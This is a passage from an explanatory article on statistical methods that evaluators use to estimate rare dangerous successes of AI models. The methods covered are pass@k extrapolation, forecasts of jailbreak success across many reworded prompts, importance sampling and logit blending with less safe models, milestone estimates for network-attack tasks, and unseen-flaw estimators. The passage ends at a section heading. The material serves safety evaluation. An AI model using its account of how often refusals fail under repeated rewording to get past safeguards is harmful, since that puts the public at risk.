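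The theorem also treats the tasks as random draws from a larger supply, and uses only the pooled counts. An evaluator who cares about particular tasks can use each task's record as evidence about its own success probability. For example, AISI reports that Claude Mythos Preview completed a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network in three of ten attempts. A 95% confidence interval for its success probability runs from about 7% to 65%. Even at 7%, the model would almost certainly succeed at least once in 100 attempts. But for a task with no successes, a few dozen failures can't rule out success within 1,000 attempts.

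The theorem assumes that attempts are independent and that every task gets the same number of them. It doesn't directly cover giving hard tasks more attempts, as Kazdan and colleagues do. Singh and Singh warn that the extra attempts don't by themselves remove the need to assume a shape at large k.

### More tasks or more attempts

A fixed budget can go toward more tasks, which makes estimates more precise, or toward more attempts per task, which allows pass@k to be measured directly at larger k. At $10 per attempt, $200,000 pays for ten attempts at each of 2,000 tasks or 1,000 attempts at each of 20. Testing 2,000 tasks would give pass@10 to within about 2 percentage points, but any figure for pass@1,000 would depend heavily on the shape assumed for the extrapolation. Testing 20 tasks would give a direct but rough measurement of pass@1,000. If the model solved half of them, the 95% confidence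 interval would run from 27% to 73%.

In *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, Yang (2026) tested how far beyond the sampled budget pass@k can be forecast. The test compared a 1.5-billion-parameter model with five further-trained versions of it on 3,000 mathematics problems. Yang fitted a statistical model with no fixed shape to 256 attempts per problem and recorded its forecasts before measuring pass@k up to k = 4,096.

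The forecasts were good near 256 attempts. The original model was forecast to catch up with the four versions trained by reinforcement learning after 196 to 321 attempts, and it did so after 178 to 234. At 4,096 attempts, the 90% intervals still contained all the measured differences, but the intervals were about 6 percentage points wide and the differences were less than 1 point. For two of the five versions, the central forecast put the wrong model ahead.

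Yang explains the loss of accuracy with two problems, one with a success probability of 0.001 per attempt and the other 0.00001. For each problem, the model has at least a 77% chance of failing all 256 attempts. With 4,096 attempts, it would solve the first 98% of the time and the second 4%.

Yang recommends making enough attempts per task to cover the largest k of interest, then using the rest of the budget for more tasks. He also reduced the sampling needed by making 4,096 fresh attempts only at the 700 problems where at least one model had eight or fewer successes in the first 256. The other 2,300 were so easy that counting them as solved at larger k changed the results by less than 0.002 percentage points. This selection saves less in a dangerous-capability test where the model fails most tasks, because most of them would need the extra attempts.

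If the largest k of interest is 50,000, most evaluators lack the budget to follow this advice on even one task. They need either a defensible assumption about the difficulty distribution or information beyond the success counts, such as how close each failed attempt came to succeeding.

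## Estimating successes too rare to observe

Even if every attempt fails, the evaluator can often learn more than the score alone provides. With access to the model's token probabilities, they can calculate the probability of a specific dangerous answer, even if the model never gave it. On a long task, they can see how far each attempt got before failing. Several methods use this kind of information to estimate very small success probabilities.

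### Extrapolating from the most effective prompts

Attackers can reword a request instead of repeating it, and some wordings work much better than others. Jones and colleagues therefore estimate the probability that each prompt draws out a dangerous behaviour, then use the largest of these probabilities to predict how high the maximum would be across a larger number of prompts.

For most of their tests, they chose a specific dangerous sentence in advance and calculated the model's probability of writing it. This takes a single pass through the model, because the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The result is above zero even if the model would write the sentence only once in a hundred million answers. But this probability understates the danger, because it leaves out every other way of giving the same information.

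The extrapolation uses extreme-value theory, the part of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Each probability p becomes a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p. Let S(ψ) be the share of prompts that score above ψ. For many distributions, log S(ψ) is close to a straight line, aψ + b, once ψ is large, and Jones and colleagues fit that line to the ten highest scores. The best of n prompts should score roughly where S(ψ) equals 1/n. Solving for its probability, pₙ, gives

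$$-\log p_n = C\,n^{-d},\qquad d=-\frac{1}{a},\quad C=e^{b/a}$$

The slope a is negative, so d is positive. The formula has the same form as Brown's formula for pass@k, with the number of prompts in place of the number of attempts.

For example, suppose the best of 100 prompts typically succeeds with probability 10⁻⁸ and the best of 1,000 with probability 10⁻⁶. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 8 to 6, and the formula predicts the same proportional shrinkage with each further tenfold increase in prompts. The best of 100,000 prompts would then succeed about once in 2,400 attempts, and the best of a million about once in 340. An evaluator who tried 1,000 prompts once each would almost certainly have seen no successes.

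Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude models with requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, although 72% of the forecasts were within one order of magnitude. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time. A simpler method that fitted a normal distribution to all the scores was too low 72% of the time, probably because ordinary prompts dominated the fit.

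They also forecast the chance that at least one of up to 500,000 prompts, each answered once, would produce the chosen sentence. Forecasts made from 1,000 prompts were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude.

A smaller test counted any answer that contained a key word for the substance. This required repeated sampling, usually 100 answers to each of 10,000 prompts. The average error fell to 0.17 orders of magnitude, probably in part because the probabilities were much larger. But the fit needs about ten prompts with a measured probability above zero, so this version can't help an evaluator who has seen no successes.

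The largest extrapolation in these tests was about a thousandfold. Jones and colleagues also assume that later prompts come from the same source as the tested ones, but a determined attacker learns from failures and writes better prompts.

### Importance sampling

Another approach is to sample from a different source, where successes are common, and correct for the difference. This is called importance sampling. Let P(x) be the probability of an output x under the original model and Q(x) its probability under an altered model. If s(x) is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, the original model's success probability is

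$$p=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}\left[\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\,s(x)\right]$$

Suppose the altered model succeeds in one attempt in ten, and each successful output is 10,000 times as likely under the altered model as under the original. A hundred attempts give about ten successes, and each counts as 1/10,000 of a success. The original model's estimated success rate is therefore 10 × 0.0001 / 100, or one in 100,000. Getting ten successes from the original model would take about a million attempts.

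The same correction works for random inputs. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) fed random strings to small language models and estimated how often a particular token would be the most likely next one. They chose tokens for which this probability, measured with about 4.3 billion samples, was between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method was then limited to 65,536 runs of the model, too few for ordinary sampling to find most of these events even once.

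Importance sampling, which used inputs chosen to make the token more likely, did best. The second-best method works even if no success is observed. It splits the model's internal activity into two parts, treats them as independent, and recombines the parts from different runs. Each of n runs supplies both parts, so there are n² combinations, and the estimate is the share of them that would produce the token.

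Parulekar and Liu (2026) retested these methods in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* and found that importance sampling often gave an estimate of zero for the rarest tokens because it found no input that produced them. Wu and Hilton had adjusted each method's estimates using the known true probabilities, which an evaluator wouldn't have. The recombination method avoided zeros but tended to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu's own method was less biased, but it scored worse than recombination when they penalized underestimates heavily. A safety evaluator would usually want that penalty, so recombination may be the better choice despite its bias.

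These experiments covered only single-token outputs from models with at most four layers. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) applied importance sampling to whole answers from models with up to about 14 billion parameters. They made each model less safe by adding a vector to its internal activity, a technique called steering, and sampled from the steered model. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. About 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability near one in 10,000.

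The estimates were checked against 10,000 ordinary samples per request, leaving out requests where none of those samples succeeded. The accuracy of estimates far below 1 in 10,000 is therefore largely untested. For one request to the model Phi-4, the estimate was 5 in a trillion, but it rose to 1.5 in a thousand after a harmless-looking rewording. Even an accurate estimate for one prompt can therefore be a poor guide to what an attacker could get by trying several.

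Long attempts are harder because the ratio P(x)/Q(x) is a product over all the tokens. If each token's contribution to the logarithm of this ratio varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.1, the logarithm has a standard deviation of 1 after 100 tokens and 10 after 10,000. At 10,000 tokens, two attempts one standard deviation apart would differ in weight by a factor of about 22,000, and a handful of attempts would determine the whole estimate. Angell and colleagues reduce this problem by letting the original model take over partway through an answer. They tested their method only on single answers from models that don't reason at length first, and it requires access to the model's weights.

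### Blending in a less safe model

Pernice and Aranguri avoid these weights in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, a forum post. They blend the original model with a less safe version and measure how the success rate changes with the mixture. Before choosing each token, a language model gives every candidate a numerical score called a logit. The blended model uses

$$\text{logits}(\alpha)=\alpha\,\text{logits}_{\text{original}}+(1-\alpha)\,\text{logits}_{\text{less safe}}$$

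At α = 1 the blend is the original model, and at α = 0 it is the less safe one. Pernice and Aranguri found that the logarithm of the rate at which the model complied with a harmful request was roughly linear in α when the rate was below 50%. They fit a line to blends that complied often enough to measure and extended it to α = 1.

Suppose the blends at α = 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 comply with 40%, 8% and 1.6% of attempts. Each step of 0.1 divides the rate by five, so the forecast for the original model (α = 1) is 0.013%, or about one in 7,800. But the three measurements can't rule out that each step beyond 0.7 divides the rate by only 2.5, in which case the true rate would be 0.1%, eight times the forecast.

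Pernice and Aranguri acknowledge that the straight line is an empirical pattern and may not hold elsewhere. The fit also leaves out any blend with no successes, because zero has no logarithm. With 100 attempts, a blend whose true rate is 0.3% enters the fit only if it succeeds at least once, and its measured rate is then at least 1%. This probably makes the line too flat and the forecast too high.

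They tested the method on Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, and a version of it whose tendency to refuse had been removed. From a standard set of 200 harmful requests, they kept those the original model refused 100 times out of 100. The method then had to identify which of these the original model would comply with at least once in 100,000 attempts. Blending needed up to 30 times fewer attempts than ordinary sampling to do this equally well, and it outperformed importance sampling.

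This test scored ranking, measured by how often a method gave a higher estimate to a request that eventually succeeded than to one that never did. The score would have been the same if every estimate had been ten times too low. The comparison with importance sampling was also somewhat uneven, because Pernice and Aranguri sampled from the fully unsafe version, while Angell and colleagues tune their altered model to stay close to the original.

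The altered models in both studies are mainly more willing to comply, so these results measure how often safeguards fail. In a dangerous-capability test, a model may instead fail because it lacks skill. The evaluator then needs an altered version that is better at the task, perhaps through further training. Pernice and Aranguri suggest that blending would work for any test with a pass-or-fail result, but they haven't tried it on long tasks.

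### Multiplying milestone success rates

Engineers often estimate the chance of a rare failure by splitting it into a series of more likely steps. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) applies this approach to extremely long or repetitive answers. The method keeps the prompts that produce the most extreme answers, generates variations whose answers are at least as extreme, and repeats. If it keeps the top 10% three times and 20% of the last group reaches the target, the estimated probability is 0.1³ × 0.2, or 0.02%. The method needs only the model's answers, and it worked on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with as few as 200 prompts. But it requires a graded score, and the probabilities apply to artificial strings of tokens, not to prompts users would type.

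For long agent tasks, the natural steps are milestones, such as getting into a network and then finding a password. Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind used milestones in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024). They started the model at each milestone as if it had completed the earlier ones, measured how often it reached the next, and combined these rates to estimate the success rate for the whole task. In its simplest form, the estimate is the product of the rates.

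If a task has five milestones and the model passes each 30% of the time, the product of those rates is 0.3⁵, or 0.24%. A hundred full attempts would have a 78% chance of producing no successes. A hundred attempts at each milestone would give an estimate of the product with a standard deviation of only about a third of the true value.

The calculation is exact if each rate applies to attempts that passed the earlier milestones. Starting from a state that a person has prepared can break this condition. For example, a model might plan carefully in half of its attempts and pass each of five milestones 50% of the time in that half, but only 10% of the time in the other half. Testing each milestone separately would give a success rate of 30%. But full attempts that get past the first milestone are mostly the careful ones, so the chance of completing all five is ½ × (0.5⁵ + 0.1⁵), or 1.6%.

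The table gives the true chance of completing the task in four cases where tests from prepared states would all show 30% per milestone.

| What happens in full attempts | Chance of passing all five |
|---|---:|
| Milestones are independent | 0.24% |
| Half the attempts pass each milestone at 50%, half at 10% | 1.6% |
| 30% of attempts pass everything, the rest nothing | 30% |
| The model's own untidy work lowers the last four rates to 20% | 0.05% |

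An evaluator can allow for much of this by continuing from the model's own successful attempts, with their full history. In the second case, the measured rates would be about 30%, 43%, 48%, 50% and 50%, which multiply to the correct 1.6%. This works only if enough attempts pass each milestone to give a fair sample of starting points for the next.

### Letting an expert choose the steps

If the model can't pass a milestone at all, Phuong and colleagues use a method called expert best-of-N. At each step, the model writes N possible next actions, and software ranks them from most to least probable. An expert picks the first one that seems to make progress. If that action is number i on the list, they assign the step a probability of 1/(i(i + 1)). They then multiply the probabilities of all the steps to estimate the model's chance of completing the task.

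The formula gives lower probabilities to choices further down the list, and the probabilities for all positions add up to 1. But these probabilities have little to do with how often the model would make progress alone. If every action on the list would work, the expert picks the first and the step counts as 50% instead of 100%. Ten such steps reduce the estimate to about one in 1,000 for a task the model would always complete.

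On hard steps, the main problem is that the estimate varies widely between runs. Suppose each action has a 10% chance of making progress and the ranking is no better than random. With a long enough list, the factor averages about 8%, close to the true 10%. But the median choice is seventh on the list, which gives a factor of only 1.8%, so an estimate from a few expert-guided runs will usually be much too low.

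### How both methods did in a test

Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, tested both methods on ten tasks with two to eight milestones each, using GPT-4o and GPT-3.5. They ran each task 100 times from start to finish, made 100 attempts at each milestone, and did three expert-guided runs. For later milestones, they continued from the model's own successful attempts.

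When a full run counted as successful only if it passed every milestone in order, the measured success rate fell outside the milestone estimate's 97.5% interval on just one task. When any run with the right final answer counted, the rate fell outside the interval on seven of the ten tasks, and the estimate was too low on all seven. The table shows five of the tasks, with success judged by the final answer.

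| Task | Measured success rate | Milestone estimate | Upper end of interval | Expert estimate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Change and run a small program | 3% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.8% |
| Debug a program and use its output | 40% | 36% | 45% | 5% |
| Follow puzzles through folders | 79% | 39% | 48% | 0.4% |
| Calculate volumes of freon | 91% | 56% | 65% | 0.2% |
| Double a number repeatedly | 96% | 95% | 97% | 0.4% |

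Højmark and colleagues attribute the milestone method's errors to solutions it leaves out. A model may do the steps in a different order, skip one, or find an unexpected route. In the example with five milestones, if another 1% of attempts reached the goal by a different route, the true rate would be about 1.2%, five times the estimate. The researchers deliberately chose tasks with a fixed sequence of steps, so the bias is probably worse on open-ended tasks such as breaking into a network.

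The test provides little evidence about rare successes, which milestones are meant to estimate. Nine of the ten tasks had success rates of 25% or more. On the tenth, the measured rate was 3%, and the milestone estimate was about 30 times too low. The measured rate is based on only three successes, but even the lower end of its 95% confidence interval, 0.6%, is twice the upper end of the milestone estimate's interval.

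The expert estimates were too low on every task and showed little relation to the measured rates. The flaw in the formula is clearest on the doubling task, which the model almost always completes. The estimate was 0.4%, which is what eight steps with a 50% chance each would give. Højmark and colleagues point out that adding trivial steps to an easy task can lower its estimate to that of a hard one, so no fixed rule could convert these estimates into success rates.

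An evaluator can still use milestones to find where a model gets stuck. The product of the rates is a reasonable estimate if there is only one route. Otherwise the product is more likely to be too low than too high, so the evaluator shouldn't use it as a ceiling.

### Attackers who can save their progress

The product also assumes that every failure sends the attacker back to the start. An attacker who has broken into a network may be able to save that access and retry only the next step. Consider an attacker who must pass five milestones, has a 30% chance of passing a milestone on each attempt, and can make 50 such attempts in total. The chance of finishing is about 8% if each failure erases all progress, and above 99.9% if the attacker keeps every milestone passed.

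*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much this matters when a model has passed no milestones. For a task with m milestones, each with a small probability p of success, the chance of finishing in B attempts is about Bpᵐ if failures erase all progress and (Bp)ᵐ/m! if they erase none, as long as that chance is small. On a four-milestone task, ten times as many attempts therefore make success ten times as likely in the first case and 10,000 times as likely in the second.

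They applied this to a task from the DeepMind paper on which two Gemini models had failed all ten attempts at each of four milestones. If failures erase all progress, those 40 failures show, with 97.5% confidence, that an attacker with 185 attempts at single milestones has at most a 1% chance of finishing the task. If the attacker keeps all progress, the same failures support that 1% limit for at most 10 attempts.

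Both limits hold only if no other route exists and the model does no better in a real attack than from the prepared states, whatever has happened earlier in the attack. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give an example where the second condition fails. In it, one hidden factor, favourable with probability r, determines whether the attempts in an attack all succeed or all fail. Tests at each of two milestones then give a success rate of r. Multiplying the two rates gives r², but the attack succeeds with probability r.

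## Estimating how many findings remain unseen

The methods described so far need a list of tasks. In an open-ended search, the evaluator has no such list and must estimate the number of unseen flaws from how often the known ones turned up. The most useful counts are f₁, the number of flaws found by exactly one attempt (singletons), and f₂, the number found by exactly two (doubletons). A flaw that turned up in 50 attempts was never likely to be missed, but a singleton was nearly missed, and there are probably others like it that no attempt found.

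Suppose a model makes 200 attempts to find flaws in a program, and the evaluator verifies 40 distinct flaws. Of these, 18 are singletons, six are doubletons, four appeared in three attempts (f₃ = 4), three appeared in four (f₄ = 3), and nine appeared in five or more. For simplicity, assume that no attempt found more than one flaw.

### The chance that the next attempt finds something new

The Good-Turing estimate of the discovery probability is the number of singletons divided by the number of attempts, f₁/n. In the example it is 18/200, or 9%.

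This works because the attempts are independent and use the same setup, so any of the 200 could equally well have come last. The last attempt's finding is new only if no other attempt made it, which means that it is a singleton. Of the 200 attempts, 18 found singletons, so the chance that the last one found something new was about 18 in 200. The expected number of singletons is the sum of npᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹ over all flaws, and dividing it by n gives the chance that one attempt finds a flaw the other n − 1 missed.

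That is the chance for the 200th attempt, and the evaluator wants it for the 201st. Lee and Böhme (2024), in *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen*, worked out the difference exactly. If the f's are expected counts, the chance is

$$\frac{f_1}{n}-\frac{f_2}{\binom{n}{2}}+\frac{f_3}{\binom{n}{3}}-\dots$$

plus a remainder that is negligible unless some flaw turns up in nearly every attempt. The second term in the example is 6/19,900, or 0.03 percentage points, so the correction hardly matters. Sampling error matters much more. With only 18 singletons, a 95% confidence interval for the discovery probability runs from about 5% to 14%. Lee and Böhme also used an automated search to find better formulas for particular samples, which typically reduced the mean squared error by about a fifth.

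At 9%, the model would need about 11 more attempts to find the next new flaw. Those attempts would cost about $220 at $20 each, roughly the price in the OpenBSD search. If one attempt can find several flaws, f₁/n estimates the average number of new flaws in the next attempt, which can be higher than the chance of finding at least one.

### A floor on the total

The best-known estimate of the total number of flaws comes from the statistician Anne Chao. It adds f₁²/(2f₂) to the S flaws already found:

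$$\hat S_{\text{Chao}}=S+\frac{f_1^2}{2f_2}$$

In the example, that is 40 + 18²/12, or 67, so at least about 27 flaws remain unseen.

The derivation takes only a few lines. Let λ be the average number of times a flaw turns up in n attempts, which is n times its probability p. If p is small, the flaw turns up zero times with probability e^(−λ), once with probability λe^(−λ) and twice with probability λ²e^(−λ)/2. Adding each of these over all the flaws gives the expected values of f₀ (the number unseen), f₁ and f₂. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality then says that

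$$\left(\sum \lambda e^{-\lambda}\right)^2\le\left(\sum e^{-\lambda}\right)\left(\sum \lambda^2e^{-\lambda}\right)$$

which is f₁² ≤ f₀ × 2f₂. Dividing by 2f₂ gives the formula.

The two sides are equal only if every flaw is equally easy to find. If some are harder to find than others, as they nearly always are, Chao's estimate is a lower bound that can be far below the true total. Suppose the program in the example has 50 more flaws, each with a 1 in 20,000 chance of being found in any one attempt. On average, 200 attempts would find 0.5 of these flaws, so the record would look much the same and the estimate would still be around 67. But an attacker who made 20,000 attempts would find about 32 of the 50.

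For this reason Chao's number can't serve as a safety ceiling, even with more data. Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu (2015), in *Estimating the number of unseen species*, point out that any number of kinds could be too rare to have appeared, so nobody can estimate the total without assuming a minimum probability for the rarest kind. An evaluator has no way to measure that minimum.

The upper end of the confidence interval isn't a ceiling either. In the example, the usual 95% interval for Chao's estimate runs from about 48 to 127. This interval allows for chance variation in f₁ and f₂, so 127 is a high estimate of the lower bound, and the true total could be higher.

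The estimate can also be too high if the probabilities change during the search. Twelve hours into one of Böhme's fuzzing runs, Chao's formula gave an estimate of about 6,370 program paths, but the fuzzer had found only 5,392 after a week. The formula probably overestimated because this fuzzer builds new inputs from earlier ones that reached new paths.

The jackknife, another common way to estimate the total, is based on how much smaller the count would have been with one fewer attempt. Leaving out a random attempt removes f₁/n findings on average. If the number still unseen shrinks in proportion to 1/n, the estimated total is S + f₁(n − 1)/n, or 58 in the example.

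Higher-order jackknives allow the number unseen to follow a more complicated curve. When n is large, the second-order jackknife adds about 2f₁ − f₂ to the flaws already found, the third-order 3f₁ − 3f₂ + f₃, and the fourth-order 4f₁ − 6f₂ + 4f₃ − f₄. In the example these give totals of about 70, 80 and 89. Each order assumes a different shape for the rest of the discovery curve, and we can't tell from the counts which shape is right. A jackknife estimate isn't guaranteed to be either a floor or a ceiling for the true total.

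### Forecasting a longer search

In 1956 Good and G. H. Toulmin published a way to forecast the new findings within a stated budget, without estimating the total. If the search continues for t times as many attempts as it has had so far, the expected number of new findings is

$$t f_1-t^2f_2+t^3f_3-t^4f_4+\dots$$

A flaw counts as new if the first n attempts miss it and at least one of the next tn finds it, which has probability e^(−λ)(1 − e^(−tλ)). Expanding the bracket as a power series gives tλe^(−λ) − t²λ²e^(−λ)/2 + …. Apart from their signs and the powers of t, these terms are the probabilities that the flaw turns up exactly once, exactly twice and so on in the first n attempts. Summing these probabilities over all flaws gives the expected values of f₁, f₂ and so on.

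For Corbet's butterflies, the formula takes the 118 species caught once, subtracts the 74 caught twice, adds the 44 caught three times, and so on, giving an estimate of 75 new species in another two years. For the 40 flaws, doubling the search by making another 200 attempts should reveal 18 − 6 + 4 − 3, or about 13, new flaws. The nine more common flaws would each add one if found an odd number of times and subtract one if found an even number of times. Which of these happens is close to random, so it is better to leave them out.

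*The Unseen Species Problem Revisited* (Eriksson, 2026) shows how to put a prediction interval around forecasts up to t = 1, as long as the sample is large and each attempt finds at most one thing. At t = 1, the variance of the error is roughly the number of findings so far plus the forecast. Here that is 40 + 13 = 53, which gives a 95% interval from zero to about 27. Reporting only "13 more flaws" would overstate what 200 attempts can establish.

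When t is above 1, the powers of t grow quickly and magnify the chance variation in the later counts. For 400 more attempts (t = 2), the first four terms add up to −4, but the number of new flaws can't be negative. A flaw that turned up in 12 attempts would subtract another 4,096.

Efron and Thisted shrank the later terms by multiplying the term for fᵢ by the probability of at least i successes in k trials, each with a 1/(1 + t) chance of success. Orlitsky and colleagues showed that this is equivalent to stopping the series at a random point and averaging over the possible stopping points. The estimate tends to be too high when the series stops after a positive term and too low when it stops after a negative one, so averaging partly cancels the errors. Orlitsky and colleagues also proved the first guarantees for this method and found that a success chance of 2/(2 + t) works better, with k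 equal to half the base-3 logarithm of nt²/(t − 1), rounded up.

For t = 2 and n = 200, k is 4 and the multipliers are 0.94, 0.69, 0.31 and 0.06. The forecast becomes

$$1.875\times18-2.75\times6+2.5\times4-1\times3\approx 24$$

Efron and Thisted's own multipliers give 23. The table shows forecasts for several search lengths. The unsmoothed forecasts exclude the nine common flaws.

| Further attempts | t | Unsmoothed forecast | Smoothed forecast |
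|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 0.5 | 8 | not needed |
| 200 | 1 | 13 | not needed |
| 400 | 2 | −4 | 24 |
| 1,000 | 5 | −1,435 | 42 |

### Why forecasts fail beyond a few times the sample

Smoothing makes the forecasts look sensible at any t, but they aren't reliable at any t. Orlitsky and colleagues measured the error as a share of tn, the most new findings that tn further attempts could make if each finds at most one. Always guessing half of that maximum gives a mean squared error of at most 1/4. For the smoothed forecast, the worst-case error is about n^(−1/t), leaving out a constant. To keep the error below some level δ, t therefore has to satisfy

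$$t\le\frac{\log n}{\log(1/\delta)}$$

where the logarithms are natural. They also proved that no other method can extend this range by more than a constant factor.

If the evaluator accepts a typical error of a tenth of the maximum, δ is 0.01. The forecast can then reach t = 1.2 with 200 attempts (log n = 5.3) and t = 2.9 with 600,000 attempts (log n = 13.3). The evaluator needs 3,000 times as much data to forecast about 2.5 times as far, measured in multiples of the sample. Even this guarantee is loose for a small search, because a tenth of the maximum in the example would be about 23 flaws, more than the forecast itself.

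This limit has the same cause as the limit on forecasting pass@k. A distant forecast depends on flaws too rare to have affected the counts, like the 50 extra flaws in the earlier example.

Forecasts can be more accurate on real data than in the worst case. Orlitsky and colleagues accurately forecast the number of different words in *Hamlet* from a random fifth of the play's words (t = 4). On all their real datasets, the smoothed forecast beat the older methods they tried, including one that used the jackknife.

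The smoothed forecast's error bars can be unreliable. Eriksson drew 1,000 samples at a time from eight populations, including the words of *Hamlet* and American surnames, and checked how often a nominal 95% interval around the forecast contained the truth. Depending on the population, it did so 48% to 93% of the time at t = 2 and 0% to 90% of the time at t = 5, even though 5 is below log 1,000, which is 6.9. The intervals allowed for variance but not for the bias that smoothing introduces.

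Eriksson also offers a replacement that chooses the multipliers by minimising a bound on the worst-case error. At t = 5, its intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time for seven of the populations and 78% for the eighth, in which 5,000 kinds were equally common. The replacement looks like the better choice for t between 1 and log n, although nobody seems to have tried it on a model's findings yet.

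Forecasting further requires an assumption about the rare flaws, such as that the number of findings keeps growing as a power of the number of attempts. Eriksson estimates the exponent as f₁/S, which is 18/40 = 0.45 in the example, and forecasts S[(1 + t)^(f₁/S) − 1] new findings. This gives 15 new flaws in the next 200 attempts, close to the Good-Toulmin figure, and 279 in the next 20,000. The forecast of 279 depends almost entirely on the assumption, since a program with only 67 flaws could have produced the same record.

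### What six false reports would do

All these estimates rely heavily on singletons, and most false reports enter the record as singletons. If the evaluator's checks were too lenient and six of the 18 singletons aren't real flaws, the correct record has 34 findings, 12 of them singletons.

| Estimate | With the six false reports | Without them |
|---|---:|---:|
| Chance that the next attempt finds something new | 9% | 6% |
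| New flaws in the next 200 attempts | 13 | 7 |
| Total, by first-order jackknife | 58 | 46 |
| Total, by Chao's formula | 67 | 46 |
| New flaws in the next 20,000 attempts, by power law | 279 | 139 |

Removing six singletons lowers Chao's estimate from 67 to 46. The formula squares the number of singletons, so cutting them by a third reduces the estimated number of unseen flaws from 27 to 12. The true total could be as low as 46, so 67 was too high to be a floor. Counting one flaw as several similarly inflates the estimate.

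Checks that are too strict cause the opposite error. If a real flaw appears only under an unusual configuration and the evaluator can't reproduce it, the evaluator discards a genuine singleton and every estimate in the table falls. This mistake is the more dangerous one in a safety evaluation, so singletons are worth a second check before they are rejected.

### Counting the theorems a model knows

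Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, applied these tools to what language models know. Their method, KnowSum, estimates how many theorems or diseases a model could name if someone kept asking. It has five steps:

1. Ask the model the same question many times. For theorems, they asked 30,000 times for a list of 20 names. For diseases, they asked 3,000 times for a list of 50.
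2. Discard invalid answers by checking them against Wikipedia and two mathematical databases, or against a standard catalogue of diseases.
3. Merge different names for the same thing.
4. Count how many items turned up once, twice and so on.
5. Use Efron and Thisted's smoothed formula to forecast how many new items would turn up in 100 times as many answers, and add the items already found.

The nine models tested date from 2023 to early 2025, so the figures describe systems well behind those of late 2026. The table shows six of the nine.

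| Model | Theorems found | Estimated total | Diseases found | Estimated total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 702 | 1,189 | 589 | 1,096 |
| GPT-3.5 | 868 | 1,064 | 523 | 706 |
| Llama 3 70B | 1,432 | 1,706 | 1,777 | 7,564 |
| Mistral 7B | 753 | 1,194 | 859 | 1,276 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 148 | 241 | 193 | 752 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 515 | 298 | 306 |

The estimates change some rankings. GPT-3.5 named more theorems than GPT-4o, but GPT-4o has the higher estimated total because more of its theorems were rare. DeepSeek-V3 named fewer diseases than Gemini 1.5 Flash, but its estimated total is more than twice as high. Li and colleagues conclude that ordinary tests miss much of what models know, and that the models in their experiments typically expressed only 20% to 50% of what they knew.

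The idea is good, and the forecasts closely matched the truth when Li and colleagues tested them by hiding between half and three-quarters of the answers. But these tests only went up to t = 3, and the published totals use t = 100. Even if all 600,000 theorem names were independent, log n would be about 13, well below 100. The error bound n^(−1/t) at t = 100 would be 0.88, which is worse than the 0.25 for always guessing half the maximum.

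The published figures contain signs that the extrapolation went wrong. Li and colleagues made separate estimates for theorems alone and for a wider group that also includes lemmas, laws, formulas and other results. DeepSeek-V3's estimated total is 241 for theorems but 203 for the wider group, and Gemini 1.5 Flash's is 515 for theorems but 478 for the wider group. Similarly, the estimates for Mistral 7B are 1,723 diseases of particular parts of the body but 1,276 diseases of any kind. A part can't be larger than the whole, so at least one estimate in each pair is wrong. GPT-4o's lead of 125 theorems over GPT-3.5 is therefore weak evidence that it knows more theorems.

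Whatever the data, the smoothed forecast levels off as t grows, approaching kf₁ − [k(k − 1)/2]f₂ + …, which is the kth-order jackknife. Li and colleagues chose t = 100 because their estimates levelled off at around t = 80, which they took as a sign that going further would add little. They mostly used k = 8. At t = 100 the formula then multiplies f₁ by 7.65, already close to its limit of 8, so their estimated totals are in effect high-order jackknife estimates.

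The choice of k can determine the result almost by itself. In another experiment, the models answered 340 biomedical questions, and Li and colleagues estimated how many subject keywords the models' correct answers would cover if there were more questions. Mistral 7B covered 630 keywords, and its estimated total was 6,596. The formula gives that total if all 630 were singletons and k is 10, the value they used for this model. With k = 6, the same 630 singletons would have given about 4,280. Across the nine models, the share of knowledge supposedly expressed was 10% for the model with k = 10, 12% to 14% for those with k = 8, and 15% for those with k = 6, so the differences between models mostly reflect the choice of k.

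The 20 names in each list aren't independent either. A model asked for 20 theorems tends to avoid repeats and to start with the famous ones. GPT-4o named the Pythagorean theorem 29,848 times in 30,000 lists, or about once per list. If each name were drawn independently at the same overall frequency, about a third of the lists would have left it out. The independent unit is the list, so n is 30,000 and log n is about 10.

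Evaluators face the same problem whenever one attempt can turn up several flaws. They should count the attempts in which each flaw appeared. Eriksson shows that the Good-Toulmin forecast still works up to t = 1 if the number of findings per attempt is limited, but the possible error is larger. With 20 findings per attempt, the worst-case bound on the typical error is about 4.5 times what it would be for the same number of independent findings. Nobody has yet found a satisfactory prediction interval for this case. As a rough check, Eriksson suggests counting the pairs of findings that first appeared in the same attempt. If such pairs are few compared with the number of findings, the dependence between findings is probably too small to matter.

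## Comparing independent searches by their overlap

Estimates based on attempts under one setup can't account for flaws that the setup never finds. A second search, by a different model or a human team, can find some of them, and the overlap between the two searches gives another estimate of the total number of flaws. Biologists call this method capture-recapture. They catch, mark and release some animals, then check what share of a later catch is marked. C. G. J. Petersen first used it in 1896, to count plaice.

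### Estimating the total from two searches

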